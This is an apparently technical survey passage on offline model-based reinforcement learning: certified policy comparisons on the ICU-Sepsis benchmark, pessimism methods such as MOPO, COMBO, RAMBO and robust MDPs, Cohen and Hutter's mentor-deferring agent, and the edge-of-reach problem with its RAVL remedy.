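Almost all of these certified comparisons are between policies that never leave the supported actions, whose values don't depend on the completion rule anyway. Among pairs in which at least one policy can take an unsupported action, the results are much weaker:

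| Hidden benefit allowed, as a share of the maximum | Comparisons certified |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| 10% | 24.9% |
| 25% | 14.6% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| Any amount | 6.6% |

Half of the claims that need the assumption have a breakdown value of 0.09 or less, so very small hidden benefits can overturn them. For BCQ without the filter, a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit is only 0.4 percentage points of survival.

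The mean rule ranks this version of BCQ third among the 19 fixed policies, but the bounds don't certify it above any of the others. Without the assumption, they don't certify any policy above the clinicians or even random doses. The best supported policy's 0.875 is below the upper limits for the clinicians (0.892) and random doses (0.997). Ruling out the possibility that random dosing saves 99.7% of patients requires medical knowledge, or outcome data that the benchmark leaves out.

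Alif and colleagues recommend publishing an interval for each policy, along with the probability that the policy takes an unsupported action. An interval would not cover every design choice in a medical benchmark. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that conclusions about policies also depend on the timing of interventions and how far treatment is personalised, and that effectiveness and safety don't always improve together.

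### Tests in worlds with known dynamics

ICU-Sepsis can't show whether certified claims are true, because nobody knows what the unsupported treatments would have done. Alif and colleagues therefore applied the same construction to simulators. Their main simulator comes from *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019). It tracks heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose, and one simulated patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose less stable. The eight actions are the combinations of antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors. A patient dies when at least three of the four readings are abnormal at once, and leaves hospital when all four are normal and all treatment has stopped.

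The first test used the simulator's true transitions for supported actions, so the only uncertainty came from the completion. None of the 152,237 certified claims was wrong. The theorem guarantees this for 110,330 of them without any assumption, so those claims only test the code. The other 41,907 rely on the assumption that there is no hidden benefit, so they are a real test, although only 11,766 remain after merging policies with identical values.

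Using either rule alone worked much less well. Among the comparisons that the bounds left undecided, the mean rule was wrong in 60.5% of the cases where it ranked one policy above the other, and the terminate rule was wrong in 15.7%.

The simulator is a favourable test of the assumption, because in most versions the doctors chose the best treatment at least 80% of the time and the rare alternatives were usually worse. Alif and colleagues therefore also tested Garnet problems, which are randomly generated worlds, and made the rare actions beneficial in some of them. In those worlds, 2,342 of the 3,459 claims that relied on the assumption were wrong. The breakdown value identified most of the unreliable claims, since only 3.0% of those with a value above 0.5 were wrong. Claims that needed no assumption were always right.

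If a benchmark has to publish a single number, the better rule depends on whether rare actions tend to help or harm. Across 15 simulated settings, the terminate rule ranked policies more accurately than the mean rule in every setting where the overall hidden benefit was negative, and in no others. A designer who knows why doctors avoided certain treatments can use that knowledge to choose a rule, but the counts alone don't help.

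### Errors in the supported transitions

In a real benchmark, the supported transitions must also be estimated. When Alif and colleagues estimated them from simulated hospital stays, 10.6% of certified claims were wrong on the sepsis simulator and 9.2% on the Garnet problems. On the sepsis simulator, taking the same number of claims from the terminate rule alone, choosing those with the largest gaps, gave a slightly lower error rate of 9.0%.

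Most of the errors did not involve unsupported actions. On the sepsis simulator, 14.4% of certified claims were wrong when both policies kept to supported actions, compared with 2.7% of the other certified claims. When both policies keep to supported actions, the interval shrinks to a single number, so even a small difference between the estimates counts as certain.

In the setting with 2,000 stays and a threshold of 5, five methods restricted to supported actions scored between 0.444 and 0.453 on the benchmark, and a version of IQL scored 0.440. The true values were between 0.364 and 0.422 for the five methods and 0.431 for IQL. The bounds certified 89 wins for the five methods over IQL, all of them wrong. This looks like model exploitation inside the supported region, where the completion rule has no effect.

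One of the five methods, VI-LCB, is itself pessimistic and lowers its estimates of the value of actions with little data. But it learned from logs the benchmark generated, so its penalties reflected gaps in those logs rather than gaps in the hospital data behind the benchmark. More such logs would shrink the penalties without correcting the benchmark's errors.

Wider intervals reduce wrong claims but allow fewer comparisons to be certified. In seven settings, Alif and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark from resampled hospital stays and used the spread of the results to widen the bounds, though resampling gives no guarantee. The share of wrong claims fell from 11.0% to 2.4%, while the share of comparisons they could certify fell from 80.2% to 49.6%.

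Hidden confounders can do far more damage. Hiding diabetes status made 43.7% of certified claims wrong, while hiding only glucose made 2.2% wrong. The error rate also depended on the clustering. With diabetes status hidden, 12.1% of claims were wrong when the simulated patients were grouped into 150 clusters, compared with 39.6% for 50 clusters. ICU-Sepsis also uses clusters, so it may have the same problem.

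Oberst and Sontag had already shown that a planner can fail in this way even with the terminate rule. They trained a policy on 1,000 simulated stays with the diabetes and glucose variables removed, using a learned model in which every unobserved action led to death. The policy never took an unobserved action. It scored higher than the doctors both in simulations in the learned model and under a standard method that reweights the recorded stays to resemble the new policy, but it did worse than the doctors in the real simulator.

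When heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen were normal, glucose usually was too, so the model learned that stopping treatment for these patients normally led to discharge. The policy therefore stopped treating such patients even when their glucose was dangerously low. Oberst and Sontag traced the mistake by picking out patients who had died but would have survived according to the model. For one of these patients, they compared the model's prediction with the full chart, which still included the glucose readings.

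## Pessimism by degrees: uncertainty penalties and worst-case models

The mean rule and the terminate rule both treat support as yes-or-no. With a threshold of 20, a treatment given to 19 patients counts as unknown, but one given to 20 counts as fully known. A planner can avoid this jump by lowering each action's value in proportion to its uncertainty, either by subtracting a penalty or by evaluating the action under the worst-case world model that remains plausible.

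### A penalty that shrinks with the count

The simplest penalty uses the visit count N(s, a):

penalised value = estimated value − λ/√N(s, a)

The designer chooses λ. The square root is there because the typical error of an average shrinks at that rate. For a deteriorating patient on the ward, the penalised values are:

| λ | a (50 patients) | b (40 patients) | c (2 patients) | Planner's choice |
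|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 | c |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.65 | c |
| 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 | tie |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.29 | b |
| 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.04 | b |

The planner chooses c when λ is below about 0.73 and b when it is above. The last row subtracts the 95% error bounds computed earlier from Hoeffding's inequality, so each entry is a *lower confidence bound*, a value that the true one probably exceeds. At the switching point, the inequality guarantees only a 65% chance that the penalty covers an overestimate, so even a low confidence requirement is enough to reject c.

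With a very large λ, the planner can no longer usefully distinguish between treatments. If it sets negative values to 0, all three treatments are worth 0 when λ is above 3.8.

In problems with several steps, the planner subtracts the penalty in every Bellman update, as VI-LCB (value iteration with lower confidence bounds) does, so the penalties add up along the plan. With λ = 1, a stable patient's value under treatment b is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.79, compared with 0.92 without penalties. The 0.10 is the penalty for the first step, for which the data include 100 patients.

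### Why it is enough to cover one good policy

Suppose that every penalty is at least as large as the error it guards against. The chosen action's true value is then at least its penalised value. Because the planner picks the action with the highest penalised value, this is at least the penalised value of the truly best action, which is at least that action's true value minus twice its penalty. The planner's loss is therefore at most twice the penalty on the best action, however poorly the record covers the others.

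With λ = 1.36, the loss for a deteriorating patient is at most 0.43 if b is truly the best treatment. If c is best, the bound is 1.92, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed 1.

*Partial coverage* means that the record has to cover only one good policy. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure it with a coefficient C*, the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the record. C* is 1 if the best policy produced the record. For the choice among a, b and c, C* is 92/40 = 2.3 if b is best and 92/2 = 46 if c is.

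For a single decision, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the loss is of order √(C*/N), where N is the size of the record. If b is the best treatment, this gives √(2.3/92) = 1/√40, the same as the count penalty. When C* is at least 2, no method can do fundamentally better. When C* is below 2, the people in the record chose the best action more than half the time, so copying their most common choice works better than pessimism, and its loss shrinks exponentially as the record grows. Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove that no version of the lower confidence bound is optimal in both cases unless the designer knows which one applies.

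For long sequences of decisions, the upper and lower limits on loss did not match. With S states and a discount factor γ, the upper limit for VI-LCB was of order √(S·C*/((1 − γ)⁵N)), while the lower limit had a third power in place of the fifth. At γ = 0.99, the two limits differ by a factor of 10,000 in the data required. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) closed this gap up to a logarithmic factor. Its guarantee also has no burn-in (a minimum record size before it applies), so the method can find a good policy from a record too small to give an accurate model overall.

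According to the matching lower limit in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, no algorithm can reliably get within ε of the best value with fewer than about

S · C* / ((1 − γ)³ · ε²)

recorded transitions, up to a constant. Halving the tolerated loss takes four times as much data. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 takes a thousand times as much.

### MOPO: subtracting an estimate of the model's error

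Counts are useless where states never repeat. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, therefore replace the count with a function u(s, a) that is at least as large as the model's error at each pair, and plan with the reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Their derivation starts from an exact formula. The difference between a policy's return in the model and its real return equals γ times the sum, over the steps of a rollout in the model, of

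(average real value of the next state the model predicts) − (average real value of the true next state)

In the ward example, where c actually saves three in ten patients, the formula gives the same overestimate as before, 0.14. The sum runs over rollouts in the model, so a planner can compute the total penalty without acting in the real world.

Nobody knows the real values in the formula, but they have a limit. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, no value exceeds r_max/(1 − γ), so the gap at each step is at most that number times the total variation distance between the model and the world. Setting λ = γ · r_max/(1 − γ) makes the penalised return a lower bound on the real return. (The paper allows rewards from −r_max to r_max. The printed constant is then too small by a factor of 2.)

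The three-step argument for lower confidence bounds works here too. For every policy π,

real return of MOPO's policy ≥ real return of π − 2λ · ε(π)

where ε(π) is the discounted sum of u along π's rollouts in the model. MOPO's policy should therefore do nearly as well as any policy whose consequences the model predicts accurately, including the behaviour policy.

The λ in this theory is very large. With γ = 0.99 and a largest reward of 1, λ is 99, so a model error of 1% lowers the reward by 0.99 at each step, almost all of the largest reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues choose λ by hand.

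Yu and colleagues also have no function u that is sure to exceed the model's error. Their program trains an ensemble of neural networks, each of which predicts an average next state and a spread around it, and uses the largest spread as u. They acknowledge that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees". The spread reflects both lack of data and chance in the world. On the ward, it would be smallest for treatment c, which has data from only two patients, and resampling had the same fault. If the networks are fitted to outcomes of 1 for survival and 0 for death, the spread is 0.50 for treatment a, 0.49 for b and 0 for c. A large network might not fit two patients so exactly, but the method does not prevent it from doing so.

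*COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared the same estimate with the model's actual error on two tasks that require robots to go beyond their recorded data, and found that it predicted the error poorly. In one task, the half-cheetah must learn to jump from a record of running. Results in the MOPO paper suggest that an accurate error estimate was not essential there. The average return was −981 without a penalty, with huge variation between runs, compared with 4,017 with MOPO's penalty and 3,819 with the model's true error as the penalty. MOPO's penalty may help mainly by making imagined steps worth less than recorded ones, as the diffusion detector seemed to do on the hopper.

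The missing guarantee is easier to see when the dataset contains expert behaviour. On a hopper dataset that mixes expert and mediocre runs, MOPO scored 23.7 and imitation of the data scored 111.9. If u were a valid upper bound on the model's error, the theorem would rule out such a gap unless the model were poor even on recorded behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that MOPO often fails to recover expert-level performance present in the dataset.

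Unlike MOReL's hard cut-off, MOPO's penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and then go back to familiar states. In the earlier example, a policy earned 0.5 per step and took an unsupported action at 1% of its steps. MOReL's model lowered its return from 50 to −24.6, whereas a penalty of 10 for each unsupported step would lower it only to 40. This flexibility keeps the approach in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with PPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm, to train real robots. It penalises epistemic uncertainty specifically, which addresses the problem with the spread.

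### COMBO: lowering values without measuring uncertainty

COMBO drops the uncertainty estimate altogether. It extends conservative Q-learning (CQL), a model-free method that lowers the values of unrecorded actions in recorded states. COMBO applies the same pressure to the states and actions that the policy reaches in imagined rollouts, and raises values for pairs in the record. In a problem small enough to store every value in a table, each update is

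Q(s, a) ← (ordinary Bellman update) − β · (ρ(s, a) − d(s, a)) / d_f(s, a)

Here ρ is the pair's share of the imagined steps, d is its share of the record, and d_f is its share of the training data, a fraction f of which is real steps. A pair's value falls if it is more common among the imagined steps than in the record, and rises if it is less common.

Suppose a policy on the ward gives c to every deteriorating patient, with f = 0.5. In that state, c makes up all of the imagined treatments and 2% of the recorded ones, so its value drops by 1.9β. Treatment b never occurs in the imagined steps, so its value rises by 2β. Treatment c therefore loses its lead once β exceeds about 0.10.

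The adjustment then changes because it depends on the current policy. If the policy stops giving c, then c becomes rarer in imagined rollouts than in the record, and the adjustment raises its value. The policy can therefore settle only on a mixture, which approaches the doctors' own as β grows. The doctors' mixture saves 55% of deteriorating patients. With a count penalty, the policy settles on b, which saves 60%. With a large β, COMBO is conservative in the strict sense that it stays near the record, whereas VI-LCB is pessimistic.

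Yu and colleagues prove that for a large enough β, the learned value of a policy, averaged over starting states, is no higher than its real value. Individual states may still have values that are too high, whereas CQL's lower bound holds at every recorded state, so COMBO can be less pessimistic overall. Yu and colleagues also prove that the learned policy's real return falls short of the behaviour policy's by at most ζ. Sampling error and model bias increase ζ, and a larger β reduces it. The proof requires the learned policy's rollouts to differ more from the recorded data than the behaviour policy's would.

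According to the paper, β may need to be quite large. On a hospital ward, a policy learned with a large β mostly reproduces what the doctors did, so a guarantee that it will do about as well as they did is easy to meet.

The 2023 workshop paper *Conservative World Models* regularises values in a similar way, although its title suggests a change to the model itself.

### Robust planning: the worst model in a set

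A planner can also leave the rewards alone and doubt the transitions. It defines an *uncertainty set* of world models that remain plausible given the record, and looks for

max over policies π of ( min over models P in the set of V_P(π) )

where V_P(π) is the policy's value in model P. A problem of this kind is a *robust Markov decision process*, or robust MDP. In the most common version, each state-action pair has its own set U(s, a) of possible next-state distributions, and the Bellman equation gains a minimum:

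V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · V(s′) ]

How pessimistic a worst-case method is depends on the size of the set of models it considers. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) traces the idea to Heger (1994), who maximised the worst possible return. Gaskett (2003) found that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. On the ward, it would value all three treatments at 0, since each might fail to save the next patient. In 2005, Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, limited the worst case to transition probabilities within some tolerance of an estimate.

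A natural tolerance for the ward is a total variation distance of λ/√N(s, a), the same size as the count penalty. The worst model within this radius moves that much probability from recovery to death. With λ = 1, the radius for c is 0.71, so its predicted survival falls from 1.0 to 0.29. For b, the radius is 0.16, and survival falls from 0.60 to 0.44. These are the penalised values in the table above, and the planner again switches from c to b at about λ = 0.73. The values cannot fall below 0, because the model can move no more than the whole probability of recovery.

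The terminate rule is the special case in which every supported pair has a radius of 0, every unsupported pair has a radius of 1, and the possible outcomes include an absorbing failure state. In the worst model, every unsupported action then leads to failure.

### Where penalties and worst cases part ways

Penalties and worst cases give the same result in Deteriorating because recovery and death differ in value by 1. In general, moving probability from one outcome to a worse one lowers the expected value by the probability moved times the difference in value between the two outcomes. A fixed penalty does not depend on this difference, which can be large or small in a longer problem.

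Take a machine that earns 0.5 per step for ever, with a discount factor of 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and a model that may misplace 1% of the probability at every step:

| Method | Value of the policy |
|---|---|
| Model taken at face value | 50 |
| Penalty of 0.01 per step | 49 |
| Worst case, if a permanent breakdown worth 0 is possible | 25.1 |
| Worst case, if all possible next states are equally good | 50 |
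| MOPO's theoretical penalty, 99 × 0.01 per step | −49 |

The small penalty does not account for the risk of a breakdown, which would eliminate all future earnings, not just 0.01. MOPO's theoretical penalty accounts for this risk by assuming that every error could reduce the return by as much as a whole future at the maximum reward. The resulting lower bound is valid, but it is below 0, the machine's lowest possible return. The worst-case model penalizes an error according to its possible consequences. It applies no penalty for harmless uncertainty, such as which of two equivalent parking bays a lorry ends up in.

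That precision depends on knowing which outcomes are possible. Cohen and Hutter object that work on robust MDPs assumes approximately known transition probabilities everywhere, which would require having observed the failures the policy is supposed to avoid. Using a radius that grows where data is scarce partly answers this objection, but someone must still include the failure in the list of states.

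Robustness also does not reduce the need for data. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2022) proves that, when the uncertainty level is small, learning a robust policy from a fixed dataset takes at least on the order of S · C/((1 − γ)³ · ε²) transitions. The lower bound for ordinary offline learning has the same form, but here C is a coverage coefficient for the robust problem.

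### Uehara and Sun's guarantee

Separate sets for each state-action pair are more pessimistic than they need to be, because they let every estimate be as wrong as possible at the same time. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, use one joint constraint. They fit a model P̂ by maximum likelihood and keep every model P in some class 𝓜 for which

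average over the record of TV( P̂(· | s, a), P(· | s, a) )² ≤ ξ

The constraint limits the total error across treatments. The ward's record holds 192 decisions, and if 192ξ = 1, an error of size δ about a treatment with n patients adds nδ² to a total that cannot exceed 1. For a patient who is already deteriorating, only one treatment's error affects the policy's value, so the worst model has all of the allowed error there. The largest error is then 1/√n, which is the count penalty with λ = 1.

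For a stable patient who would later receive b, the worst model has to split the budget between the two steps, and the total loss is 0.105. With separate sets, the loss is 0.132 (0.10 for the first step plus 0.2 × 0.16 for the second). The difference grows with the number of steps, and it becomes less likely that every estimate errs as far as it can in the harmful direction.

An average over the dataset does not constrain predictions for state-action pairs outside it, so the worst-case model can predict anything for those pairs that the class 𝓜 allows. The method therefore needs no error estimate or detector for unfamiliar pairs.

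For a finite class of models, Uehara and Sun prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy π̂ satisfies, for every comparison policy π,

V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ k/(1 − γ)² · √( C(π) · ln(k′|𝓜|/δ) / n )

Here k and k′ are constants, |𝓜| is the number of models in the class and n is the size of the record. C(π) measures how wrong a model can be on the pairs that π visits relative to how wrong it is on the record, and it never exceeds the corresponding ratio of visits. Earlier guarantees for model-based methods this general required the record to cover all policies. The proof uses the same three steps as before, with the worst-case value in place of the penalised value.

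The main assumption is that 𝓜 contains the true world. This is easy to satisfy for the ward, since 𝓜 can include every possible survival rate, but the assumption fails if the state leaves out something important. The theorem's generality also greatly increases the amount of data it requires. For problems with finitely many states, it requires about S × A/(1 − γ) times as much data as the best results for VI-LCB, ignoring constants and logarithms, where A is the number of actions. For a problem the size of ICU-Sepsis, with 713 live states and 25 actions, S × A alone is nearly 18,000.

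Finding the worst model in the set is the practical obstacle. Uehara and Sun also propose a method that avoids this search by repeatedly drawing a model at random, according to its probability given the record, and improving the policy a little in that model. The method's guarantee holds on average over the designer's prior beliefs about the world, rather than in the worst case.

### RAMBO: training the model against the policy

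Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, turn Uehara and Sun's problem into an algorithm by treating it as a game. A neural network first learns the record in the ordinary way. After that, the program alternates between changing the policy to raise its value in the model and changing the model to lower the policy's value. The model's loss function is

λ · (value of the current policy in the model) − (average log-likelihood of the recorded transitions)

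Training reduces the first term by making a next state less likely if it is better than the action's average outcome, and more likely if it is worse. The second term penalises the model for contradicting the recorded data. This second term dominates where data is plentiful, but elsewhere the first term dominates and predictions become more pessimistic.

Suppose the policy gives c to a patient in the ward who is already deteriorating. Only two of the 192 recorded decisions involve c, so the model's predicted survival rate p minimises λp − (2/192) · ln p, which gives p = 0.0104/λ (or 1, if that is smaller). With λ = 0.03, c's predicted survival falls to 0.35. Training the model against the policy that gives b lowers b's predicted survival only from 0.60 to 0.56, because a larger change would conflict with the records of 40 patients. The two treatments have equal predicted survival at about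 λ = 0.018.

Rigter and colleagues contrast RAMBO's worst-case dynamics with MOPO and MOReL, which they describe as changing only the reward. That description fits MOPO, but MOReL also redirects transitions to its failure state. In practice, RAMBO differs from MOReL in needing neither a detector nor a designated failure state.

Uehara and Sun's guarantee does not apply to Rigter and colleagues' program, which replaces the limit ξ with a fixed weight λ and the total variation distance with the usual likelihood. Gradient descent on a neural network may also stop well short of the worst model, in which case the predicted value is no longer a reliable lower bound.

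Training the model against the policy seems to matter. Without it (λ = 0), RAMBO's total score on twelve simulated-robot datasets fell from 826 to 694, although this setting worked best on some of them. In a small one-dimensional test, RAMBO also got stuck less often than COMBO. According to Rigter and colleagues, this is because COMBO's value function is pessimistic from the start, which creates false peaks between well-covered actions, while RAMBO's starts out optimistic and gradually becomes pessimistic.

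### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

All the methods above need some way to represent the failure they are meant to avoid, or at least a good estimate of which predictions to distrust. Cohen and Hutter ask whether an agent can avoid disasters that nobody has described to it. Their agent is theoretical, and it can let a *mentor*, such as a human, choose its action. Although it learns while acting rather than offline, it takes the worst-case principle further than any of the offline methods.

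The agent starts with a countable set of world models, which may be infinite, and a prior probability for each. The models may depend on the entire history, so no situation has to repeat. After each observation, the agent updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then builds a smaller set by adding models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β. If the leading models have probabilities of 60%, 25% and 10%, and β is 90%, the smaller set contains all three, because the first two add up to only 85%. The agent evaluates each plan by its lowest expected return under any model in this set, and chooses the plan for which that return is highest. A higher β admits less likely models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

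To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor's behaviour, according to their current probabilities. It calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world, and defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, the mentor's value is 0.7, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The agent defers with probability 10%. It always defers if its worst-case value is 0, meaning that every plan it has might go completely wrong.

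Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy is in the long run at least as valuable as the mentor's, while the probability of asking for help falls to 0. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, choosing heads gives a reward of 1 and choosing tails gives ½, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however high β is.

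The safety theorem concerns *unprecedented events*. Let E be any event that has not yet happened, such as a lorry leaving the road. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the prior probability of the true world model and c is a constant that depends on E. The theorem covers any event that a program within certain limits of time and memory could recognise. The designers do not need to write that program or know which event to fear.

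The proof uses an imaginary world that matches the real one until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. While the lorry stays on the road, both worlds make the same predictions, so no observation can change the ratio of their probabilities, which is the constant c. If β is high enough, the imaginary world is always in the agent's set, and any plan that takes the lorry off the road has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then either prefers another plan or asks the mentor. The imaginary world acts like an absorbing failure state, except that the set already contains one such world for every event in the class.

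The guarantee does not stop the mentor from causing E or the agent from repeating an event that has already happened. It also applies to beneficial unprecedented events, such as a cure that no doctor has ever tried.

The required β can be very close to 1. If the true world has a prior probability of 1% and the imaginary one is a thousand times less likely, limiting the risk to 1% requires β = 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period of supervision by the mentor can raise the true world's probability before the agent takes over. That could lower the required β to about 0.99999, but no further, because supervision during which the event doesn't occur leaves c unchanged.

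Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is computationally tractable only when its class of models is very simple, and they offer it as an inspiration for approximations. The performance results cover only the long run and place no bound on how long the agent might depend on its mentor.

They argue only informally that the agent can exceed the mentor's level outside toy examples like the coin. An agent with β = 0.99 should be able to use any regularity that the evidence makes more than 99% certain, and they suspect that people overlook many such regularities. They therefore expect this agent to outperform a human mentor, provided that performance does not drop suddenly as pessimism increases. By the same reasoning, an agent with β = 0.99999 could rely only on regularities that are more than 99.999% certain.

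## Learning values from short rollouts, and the errors that penalties hide

MOPO, COMBO, RAMBO and MOBILE apply pessimism in different ways but learn their policies by nearly the same procedure. That procedure can greatly overestimate values even when the world model is perfect, so a penalty may raise a method's score without correcting any error in the model.

### The usual training loop

The procedure trains two neural networks. The *actor* is the policy π. The *critic* estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Once the world model is fitted, the program repeats five steps:

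1. Draw a batch of states from the record.
2. From each one, let the current policy act in the world model for k steps.
3. Store these imagined steps alongside the recorded ones.
4. Update the critic on a mixture of both, using Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′)).
5. Adjust the actor towards actions that the critic rates more highly.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea to Sutton's work in 1990 and its modern form to the 2019 paper by Janner and colleagues that introduced MBPO. MBPO uses short rollouts so that the model's errors have little time to add up.

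Offline methods often use a k between 1 and 5, so most of the value estimate comes from the critic. If every step gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, a policy is worth 100, of which the first five steps contribute 4.9. The other 95.1 comes from the critic's estimate at the end of the rollout. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes the choice of rollout length as a dilemma, because short rollouts rely on many biased value updates, while long ones accumulate model error.

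### States at the edge of reach

Consider a chain of four states, A → B → C → D, with k = 2 and a discount factor of 0.9. The record contains only A and B. In A, B and C, the policy can move on, which pays nothing, or stop, which pays 5 and ends the episode. D is a dead end worth 0, so the best policy stops at once. A policy that always moves on produces these rollouts:

| Starting state | First step | Second step |
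|---|---|---|
| A | A → B | B → C |
| B | B → C | C → D |

Each update changes the value of the state where a step begins, using the value of the state where it ends. Steps in the table begin at A, B and C but never at D, so D's value is used as a target but never trained.

Suppose the critic starts with a value of 10 for D. Moving on then appears to be worth 9 from C, 8.1 from B and 7.29 from A, all better than stopping. The policy moves to D and earns nothing. More rollouts of the same length would not correct this, even though the model predicts every transition correctly. With k = 3, the rollout from B would continue past D and reveal its true value, but in a longer chain the same problem would occur one state later.

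In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) call D an *edge-of-reach* state, meaning that some policy can reach it at step k but none can reach it sooner. When k is 1, this describes every state the policy can reach outside the record.

They show that an error of ε in the last state's value can add up to γ^(k−t) · ε to the estimate at step t. With a discount factor of 0.99, up to 95% of the error reaches the starting state when k = 5, up to 37% when k = 100, and up to 0.7% when k = 500. Ni and colleagues extend the result to policies with memory.

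The error in the chain stays at 10, so this bound does not explain why values explode. They can explode with a neural network because the estimates for C and D share weights, so raising one tends to raise the other. If the network always puts D at 1.2 times C, each update multiplies C's value by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and a hundred updates multiply it by about 2,200. Averagers rule out this kind of feedback because they cannot enlarge differences. Training the actor adds to the problem by steering it toward the actions whose values the critic overestimates most.

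An uncertainty penalty can hide the fault. If the model's prediction for the step from C to D is uncertain, a penalty above 4 on that step makes stopping the best choice everywhere, but the critic's value for D is still 10. Once the model becomes accurate, the penalty disappears and the policy goes to D again.

### Replacing the model with the true dynamics

Sims and colleagues tested this on simulated robots by replacing the learned model with the simulator itself and changing nothing else. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalties in MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE become zero. MOPO's penalty also reflects randomness in the environment, but these simulators are deterministic. Without penalties, the three methods reduce to the same loop. If model error were the only problem, this loop should do at least as well as the original penalised methods.

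In the table, "medium" data come from a half-trained policy, "mixed" data from that policy's training history, and "medium-expert" data from a half-trained policy and an expert. The last two columns show RAVL, the remedy Sims and colleagues propose.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | Same loop, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
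| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
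| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

Five of the nine scores fall below 20. The paper's claim that existing methods "completely fail" is too strong for the half-cheetah, where two scores barely change. Still, the average score falls by more than half, which should not happen when a method is given a perfect model.

The collapse also happens gradually. When Sims and colleagues blended the learned walker model with the simulator, MOPO's performance fell as the blend became more accurate, even though they retuned its penalty weight.

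### Why imagined rewards are not the cause

The unpenalised loop also fails with a learned model, which earlier papers blamed on model exploitation. On the walker's medium-expert data, the critic's values rose above 10 billion. With a discount factor of 0.99, values that large would require rewards of about 100 million per step. The rewards that the policy collected in the model were ordinary:

| Dataset | Average reward per step in the model | Average reward per step under the true dynamics |
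|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| Hopper, mixed | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

A policy that earned 3.96 at every step forever would be worth 396, so the imagined rewards can't account for the explosion. These rewards are less informative about smaller errors. For example, if a model fails to predict that the walker falls over, the reward per step looks normal but the imagined episode lasts too long.

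Sims and colleagues then built a simple world to isolate the cause. Each action moves a point on a plane by a known amount, and rollouts start in a central square and last 10 steps instead of the full 30. Performance improved for about 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to drift towards places it had not visited, and after about 160 rounds it reached the edge and performance collapsed. The final policy headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the rewards.

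When the researchers inserted the correct values for edge-of-reach states only, training succeeded. These corrections affected 0.4% of the states used in training. This is the most direct evidence for their explanation, although nobody has the correct values in a real problem.

### RAVL: making the critic pessimistic

*Reach-Aware Value Learning*, or RAVL, drops the penalty on the world model's uncertainty. It trains several critics, usually ten, and updates each of them with the lowest estimate in the group:

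Qⁿ(s, a) ← r + γ · minᵢ Qⁱ(s′, π(s′))

Where the critics have plenty of training data, their estimates are roughly the same, so taking the minimum lowers the value only slightly. At the edge, nothing corrects the estimates, and they spread out. Suppose ten critics' estimates for D scatter independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest will average about −7.7, and the policy will stop before reaching D. Taking the minimum wouldn't help if the critics shared the same error, so RAVL adds a training term that keeps them from becoming too similar.

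RAVL takes both ideas from EDAC, a model-free method. EDAC trains its critics on recorded actions, so they give differing values to actions that the behaviour policy rarely took. RAVL also trains its critics on actions that the current policy takes in the model, which should leave the policy freer to choose actions that differ from the recorded ones.

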